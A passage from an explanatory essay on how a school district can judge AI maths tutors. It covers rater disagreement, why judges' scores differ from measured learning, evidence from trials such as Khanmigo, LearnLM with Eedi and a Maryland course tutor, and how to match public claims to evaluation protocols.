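The difficulties imply that the experts would say the tutor identified the mistake in about 25% of replies, but they said so in 52%. Shin and colleagues also tried a model with effects for five programming topics. Adding those published effects, weighted by how often each topic came up, brings all five predicted rates within about a percentage point of the experts' verdicts (last column). So the difficulties probably come from a version of the model that included topics, although the paper attributes them to the version without.

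In a model with topic effects, the difficulties describe a question that involves none of the five topics, but 239 of the 249 questions involved features particular to the programming language, and 216 involved constructing code. Both topics were associated with better diagnosis, and code construction was also associated with less relevant guidance. For the questions students actually asked, relevant guidance was the tutor's weakest point, so a developer who relied on the published conclusion would start by improving a less serious weakness.

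The 40% for guidance also needs careful interpretation, because the experts could answer "partial" on four of the criteria, including this one, and the analysis counted every "partial" as a "no". Some of the guidance that failed may have been partly relevant, which is a different problem from irrelevant guidance.

The model also did not resolve the experts' disagreements. Their severities were almost identical, but their kappas were only low to moderate, which means that they often disagreed about particular replies. The uneven split between "yes" and "no" on some criteria may have lowered those kappas. The model treats any real disagreement that remains as random variation. It would take the experts' reasons or a second round of scoring to find out whether they had made slips, read a rule differently or disagreed about what a struggling programmer needed.

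If the district uses a model, it should publish the raw scores beside the adjusted ones. When the adjustment changes which tutor comes first, the district should also identify the judges whose scores caused the change and check how many conversations from each tutor they read. In the example with the false gap, that check would show that Mr Brandt had read four times as large a share of B's conversations as of A's.

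## What judges' scores can establish about a tutor

Suppose the district has done all this carefully. Twelve teachers have judged 156 match-ups without knowing which tutor was which, and they clearly preferred A. This shows that these teachers preferred A on these scenarios. The superintendent would like to make a much bigger claim to parents, that A teaches better.

For that to be true, other teachers would have to prefer A too, and A would have to do as well on scenarios the district didn't write. It would have to teach real students as well as it taught adults playing students, and those students would have to learn more from it than from B. The version of A that the district uses next year would also have to teach like the version it tested. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence. Adding more judges would help show whether other teachers prefer A, but not whether students learn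 from it.

### Other judges, other scenarios, real students

The district can use the spread of its judges' preferences to estimate how much the result depends on who judged. A second panel tests this more directly, sometimes with disappointing results, as with the International Baccalaureate essays. The second panel should come from other schools and read new conversations, based on scenarios that someone else wrote. If A wins again, the district has evidence that the result holds for other judges and other scenarios. If A loses, a few teachers from the first panel can judge the new match-ups, which would show whether the judges or the scenarios made the difference.

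Real students are harder to imitate, mainly because they use tutors so little. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Almost all the students (96%) tried it, but the median student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in 17% of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. A role-player who keeps going for ten turns gives the judges a conversation that few of those students would have produced.

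A tutor that judges rate higher can still help students less often if students use it less. Suppose judges correctly find that tutor A gives stuck students the help they need in 60% of conversations and tutor B does so in 45%. If students turn to A after 20% of their mistakes and to B after 40%, A helps after 12% of mistakes and B after 18%.

To support a claim about real students, the district should therefore give judges a random sample of real sessions, including the dull two-line ones. It should also record how often students use each tutor, including students who never open it.

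### Do students learn more from tutors that judges prefer?

The obvious way to test whether judges' scores predict learning is to have judges score several tutors, randomly assign students to the same tutors, test the students later, and compare the two rankings. No published study appears to have done this for chatbot tutors. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March, but the trials closest to this question compare only one or two AI tutors with human tutors or ordinary practice.

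The number of students needed is probably one reason. Researchers usually report learning gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If an earlier test explains half the variation in final scores, detecting a difference that small between two tutors takes about 780 students for each, with the usual 80% power. Ranking eight tutors would take more than 6,000 students. Even then, with only eight tutors, the correlation between judges' scores and learning would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

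*EducationQ* used both judges' ratings and test results, and its judges rated dialogues higher when the student's test results had improved. But the student was a language model, and teaching that improves a language model's answers may not help a child.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarises the nearest thing to a comparison of two chatbots with real students, a 2025 trial in high-school maths by Bastani and colleagues. One group practised with unrestricted GPT-4, another with a version that had safeguards for tutoring, and a third without AI. Both chatbots improved students' work during practice. On a later test without AI, students who had used unrestricted GPT-4 did worse than those who had practised without AI, while the tutoring version neither harmed students' performance nor clearly improved it.

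Judges using almost any of the published rubrics would probably have rated the tutoring version higher, and they would have been right. But comparing the two chatbots could not have shown that the better one was no better than practising alone. Similarly, in the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low found that Khanmigo raised maths achievement by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as Khan Academy practice does without the AI.

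Performance during practice is a poor substitute for a later test. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, the earlier edition of the Stanford review, that AI improves students' work while they have it but has mixed effects once they work alone. A judge who reads a transcript in which the student reaches 5/6 sees work done with help.

Students can learn from a tutor that doesn't hold back answers. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic with or without an ordinary AI system. Those who had it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Judges using a rubric that penalised direct explanations would probably have marked that system down.

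One trial with human tutors is more encouraging for rubrics. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes an experiment with 783 tutors, some of whom received live suggestions from a program called Tutor CoPilot. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues, the tutors with suggestions were more likely to ask guiding questions and less likely to give away answers, which is behaviour many rubrics reward, and their students were more likely to master the topics. The suggestions may have helped in other ways, though, so the trial doesn't show that the guiding questions caused the students' progress.

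Judges who score a tutor's replies don't score the conditions in which students use it, which can matter as much as the replies. Oreopoulos and colleagues' trial involved more than 6,000 middle-school students on a maths platform, with and without an AI tutor. Some had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Among students under that rule, those with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the main topic they had practised, a marginally significant result. In Gallegos's study, guidance on how to use a university's course assistant for learning raised final-exam performance by 0.21 standard deviations.

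### The LearnLM and Eedi trial

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports both a kind of judges' score and a measure of learning. The trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools that used Eedi's maths platform. Students who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor, depending on their group. The platform randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor working alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted, then approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw anything.

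The supervisors approved 76.4% of 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. The students' results were:

| The student correctly answered | Hint | Human tutor alone | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

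The last row is the best evidence of learning, because students faced a new topic without fresh help. LearnLM led human tutors there by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM Team and Eedi put the probability that LearnLM did better at 93.6%, which is promising, but human tutors may have been as good. The new topic came from the next unit in the same sequence, so the result doesn't show what students remembered a month later.

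Supervision limits the conclusion much more than the sample size does. No student in the trial dealt with LearnLM alone. If substantial edits had fallen at random, only about 20% of conversations with six drafts would have had none, but supervisors made them where they thought LearnLM was going wrong. Pacing was the most common reason for editing, behind 44.3% of all edits. LearnLM kept asking questions after students had lost patience, which is Mr Brandt's complaint about tutor A. Without a supervisor, those students would have got the extra questions, and some might have given up.

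The trial therefore supports the claim that human tutors using LearnLM's drafts taught about as well as human tutors alone, and possibly better. Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* says the results suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", which the trial did not test. Eedi's chief executive called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely match one-to-one teaching at scale in a press release, although the paper describes the trial as exploratory.

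The 76.4% isn't quite a judges' score for teaching quality either. Approving a draft is quicker than rewriting it, so a busy supervisor has a reason to approve an adequate one. The edits also changed what students received, so it is hard to tell whether the drafts supervisors liked taught more. Comparing heavily edited sessions with lightly edited ones wouldn't settle this, because supervisors probably edited more when a student was struggling.

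A larger trial should give better evidence about learning. Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a study of 1,200 students, planned for April to June 2026. Each student stays in one group throughout, and the main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised test from another company. The registration is from April and gives no results. Human tutors supervise the AI in both AI groups, so even a clear success won't show what students would learn from an unsupervised AI. These two groups differ only in how much the AI knows about the student's history, and Eedi Labs expected a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them.

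### A tutor that hardly anyone used

A university trial in Maryland seems to point the other way. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added an AI tutor to their courses. Among sections of the same course, those with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower and participation in online activities, such as quizzes and discussions, 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with the tutor, but this estimate is less certain.

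Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor replaced work that students would otherwise have done. About 74% of requests to it were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% were for practice or test preparation and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement*, makes a strong case against reading the fall in grades as harm from AI tutoring. He notes from the paper's figures that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had a single session. Only two instructors ended the term with the tutor set to guide students instead of answering them directly. If the whole fall of 0.37 standard deviations had come from the students who used the tutor, their grades would have had to drop by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 divided by 0.15), which is hard to believe.

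University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* adds that the findings held even for students who had access to the tutor but never used it. Having the tutor may have changed how instructors ran their courses, or the two groups of instructors may have differed by chance, which could easily happen with 15 in each. Instructors also usually grade their own students, so a few strict graders in one group could produce part of the gap.

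The trial is weak evidence that AI tutoring lowers grades, but it is a good example of what transcripts can miss. Even if judges had given full marks to every conversation, their scores would not have covered the 85% of students who never talked to the tutor. If a student asks the tutor for the answer and then skips the practice quiz, the transcript shows the request but not the skipped quiz. A district that wants to know whether a tutor displaces other schoolwork has to track homework, quizzes and questions to the teacher, and compare classes that it assigned at random.

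Comparing students who chose to use a tutor with those who didn't doesn't establish that the tutor helped. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths practice site with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Barshay points out that the more frequent users may have been more motivated and would have done better anyway. Some trials avoid this problem by making everyone attend. In a Harvard trial of a physics tutor, the sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom, according to The Hechinger Report. Such trials show what students learn when they use a tutor, but not whether they would use it on their own.

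### Two studies from Cambridge

Two Cambridge studies that reached the news in late 2026 are easy to confuse because both favoured human tutors. *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026) summarises one of them, an experiment by Ennion and McLellan. Students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college worked on hard maths questions with a human tutor, an AI tutor or an internet search. According to a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), the AI tutor was Khan Academy's, the students had two rounds of 20 minutes, and the analysis covered 149 students' answers. The AI may have helped students keep trying, but human tutors were better at helping them master the problems and at easing stress.

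Those students had help while they worked, so the experiment measures effort and assisted performance, not what they could do alone a week later. Learning wasn't its main target. University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), an earlier account of the project, lists the targets as effort, perseverance, resilience and willingness to take on a challenge. A school might reasonably care about these, but judges would struggle to score any of them from a transcript.

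The other study is by Cambridge University Press & Assessment, the university's publishing and exams organisation. Its December 2026 announcement, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, describes AI maths teaching as fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) says the study highlights one AI tool's trouble giving high-quality feedback, which is a reason for the district to check feedback closely in its own comparison. The district should also find out whether "less effective" refers to students' test results or to experts' opinions of the feedback before treating it as a finding about learning.

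### Observation scores and the feeling of learning

Research on human teachers has gone much further in comparing judged quality with learning. In *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012), a report from the MET project, Kane and Staiger compared observers' scores for more than 1,300 teachers' lessons with the test gains of other students taught by the same teachers. On all five observation instruments they used, teachers with higher scores tended to have students who gained more, but the correlations were weak, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.3.

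A correlation of 0.2 can be useful across a whole school system, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two teachers. If scores and gains both follow bell curves, the teacher with the higher score would also have the larger gains about 56% of the time, or 60% with a correlation of 0.3. Some of this weakness comes from noisy scores. If the observation scores had a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.20 would rise to about 0.28 with perfectly reliable scores.

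The MET project later assigned classes to teachers at random, and teachers with better overall ratings produced larger gains. Those ratings combined observations with student surveys and earlier students' test gains, so the result can't be credited to observation alone.

The relationship between judges' scores and learning could be stronger for chatbots than for human teachers, because a chatbot can produce thousands of transcripts to judge and two products may differ more in how they teach than two trained teachers do. It could also be weaker, because students can quit a chatbot more easily than they can leave a class. Until someone studies this directly, a modest positive relationship seems a sensible guess. If that guess is right, a clear win with judges should make the district somewhat more confident that students would learn more from A, and a narrow win should barely change its confidence.

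Students can give lower ratings to teaching that helps them learn more. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching physics to Harvard students, who were randomly split into two groups. For one topic, one group heard a polished lecture while the other had an active class, solving problems on the same material in small groups with the instructor's help. The groups swapped for a second topic. Students scored nearly half a standard deviation higher on a test after the active class, yet they felt they had learned less from it and were less inclined to call the instructor effective.

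Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the effort of the active class as a sign of poor learning, and the lecturer's fluency as a sign of good learning. A student who has just struggled through tutor A's questions might rate it below a tutor that explained everything smoothly. A similar mistake may explain the arena's split between role-players and reviewers, though other differences between the groups could too. The experiment doesn't show that teachers reading transcripts make the same mistake. It also doesn't show that a frustrating tutor is a good one, and tutor A's student had no idea what to do next.

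Small surveys of students can also miss large effects. In the Eedi trial, tutoring raised success on the second try from 65% to over 90%. When 27 students later rated how helpful their support had been, those with tutors averaged 3.9 out of 5 and those with hints averaged 3.6. That difference could easily be due to chance.

### What ratings do better than trials

Ratings still have advantages over trials, including speed. The district's plan for twelve judges needs about 100 hours of teachers' time, while a trial takes at least a term and involves hundreds of children, some of whom will get the worse tutor. It makes sense to have adults read a tutor's conversations before any child relies on it.

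Ratings also show where a tutor goes wrong. A trial might show that students learned no more from A than from ordinary practice, but A's developer would not know from that result what to fix. Judges can report that A asks a third question when a student is already lost. In the Eedi trial, for example, the supervisors' edits revealed LearnLM's trouble with pacing, which the students' results alone would not have shown.

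An average can hide rare faults. Suppose A says something dangerous or cruel in one conversation out of 500. In a trial where 600 students each have one conversation with A, one or two would see it, and the average test score wouldn't move. Judges can catch such a fault, but they have to read many conversations to do so. A sample of 156 conversations from A has a 27% chance of including at least one such case, and the district would need about 1,500 for a 95% chance. In practice, software can flag suspicious replies among thousands, and people can check those along with a random sample of the rest.

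That random sample matters because a review of only the drafts that supervisors changed would miss any error they had approved. The LearnLM Team and Eedi report five factual errors and no harmful content among LearnLM's 3,617 drafts, but the review covered only the drafts that supervisors had edited or rewritten.

The speed of judging also matters when a tutor changes. The Eedi trial used a version of LearnLM built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but when the results came out, the paper recommended Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the trial hadn't tested. Schools will often be unable to buy the version that a trial tested. The district can keep its scenarios and run them again whenever A changes, then have judges compare old and new conversations without knowing which is which. If the new version teaches similarly, the earlier evidence about learning probably still applies. If it now explains things where it used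 to ask questions, the district should treat it as a different tutor.

### When the developer runs the evaluation

Google wrote the scenarios and the rubric, recruited the judges and analysed the scores in evaluations that its own models won. Google and Eedi also both had products in the classroom trial. The results may still be right. Few other organisations would pay for 10,000 assessments, and the LearnLM papers describe their methods in more detail than most academic papers do.

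An evaluation involves dozens of choices, and a team that believes in its own idea of good teaching will tend to make them in its own favour without meaning to. One of these choices is which results to publish. Suppose a company compares its tutor with an equally good one in five small evaluations, each with different scenarios. Its tutor will come out ahead in at least one of them about 97% of the time, so a reader who sees only that one learns nothing about which tutor is better.

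When a company reports that its own tutor won, readers may suspect that it chose a favorable evaluation. The company can address this doubt by publishing its plan, including the scenarios, criteria and main comparison, before it collects any conversations. It can also list every other evaluation it ran. If it releases each judge's scores, outsiders can check the analysis. If it also releases the transcripts, they can have new judges score the same conversations with a different rubric, which would show whether the win depended on the company's view of teaching.

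Reusing the transcripts can't resolve complaints about the scenarios or about how the company set up its rivals' tutors. To address those, outsiders have to write their own scenarios and collect new conversations, ideally after asking each company how its tutor should be configured. A full replication is expensive, and the models may have changed before it is finished. It would be cheaper for the company to run the evaluation and for an outside group to supply half the scenarios, after the company has frozen the version it is testing. Readers could then see whether the company's tutor wins only on the company's own scenarios.

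A result that goes against the evaluator's interest deserves less suspicion of bias. The University of Maryland built the assistant it tested. Barshay reports that its provost asked for the study before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students, and that the university published the embarrassing result. Bartanen's objections still apply, because an evaluator with no reason to flatter a tutor can draw the wrong conclusion about it.

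### What each claim needs

The district can use the table below to match its announcement to its evidence, or to check a company's advertisement. In every protocol where judges compare tutors, the tutors' identities are hidden, the order in which judges see them is balanced, and the list of scenarios is fixed in advance.

| Claim | Protocol it needs |
|---|---|
| "These teachers preferred A on these scenarios" | Match-ups on the same scenarios, with wins, losses and ties all published |
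| "Maths teachers prefer A" | A dozen or more teachers chosen to represent the rest, many different scenarios, and an analysis that allows for differences between judges |
| "A gives stuck students new help more often than B" | A precise criterion, judges who have passed a test on it, and their agreement on that criterion |
| "A is good enough to use" | A standard set before scoring, and judges whose severity the district has checked against agreed answers |
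| "A rarely says anything false or unsafe" | Thousands of replies, with people checking the flagged ones and a random sample of the others |
| "Students like A better" | Real students who use both tutors in random order and answer the same question about each |
| "Students will use A" | Usage records for every student offered A, including those who never open it |
| "Students learn more from A than from B" | Random assignment to A or B, and a test without either tutor at least a week later that counts everyone assigned |
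| "A is better than ordinary practice" | The same trial with a group that practises for as long without a tutor |
| "A teaches well without supervision" | A trial in which students receive A's replies unedited |
| "The new version of A is as good as the old one" | The same scenarios run on both versions and judged together, with a new trial if the teaching style has changed |
| "Our tutor beats its competitors", from its developer | A plan published in advance, released transcripts and scores, and a repeat by outsiders with their own judges and scenarios |
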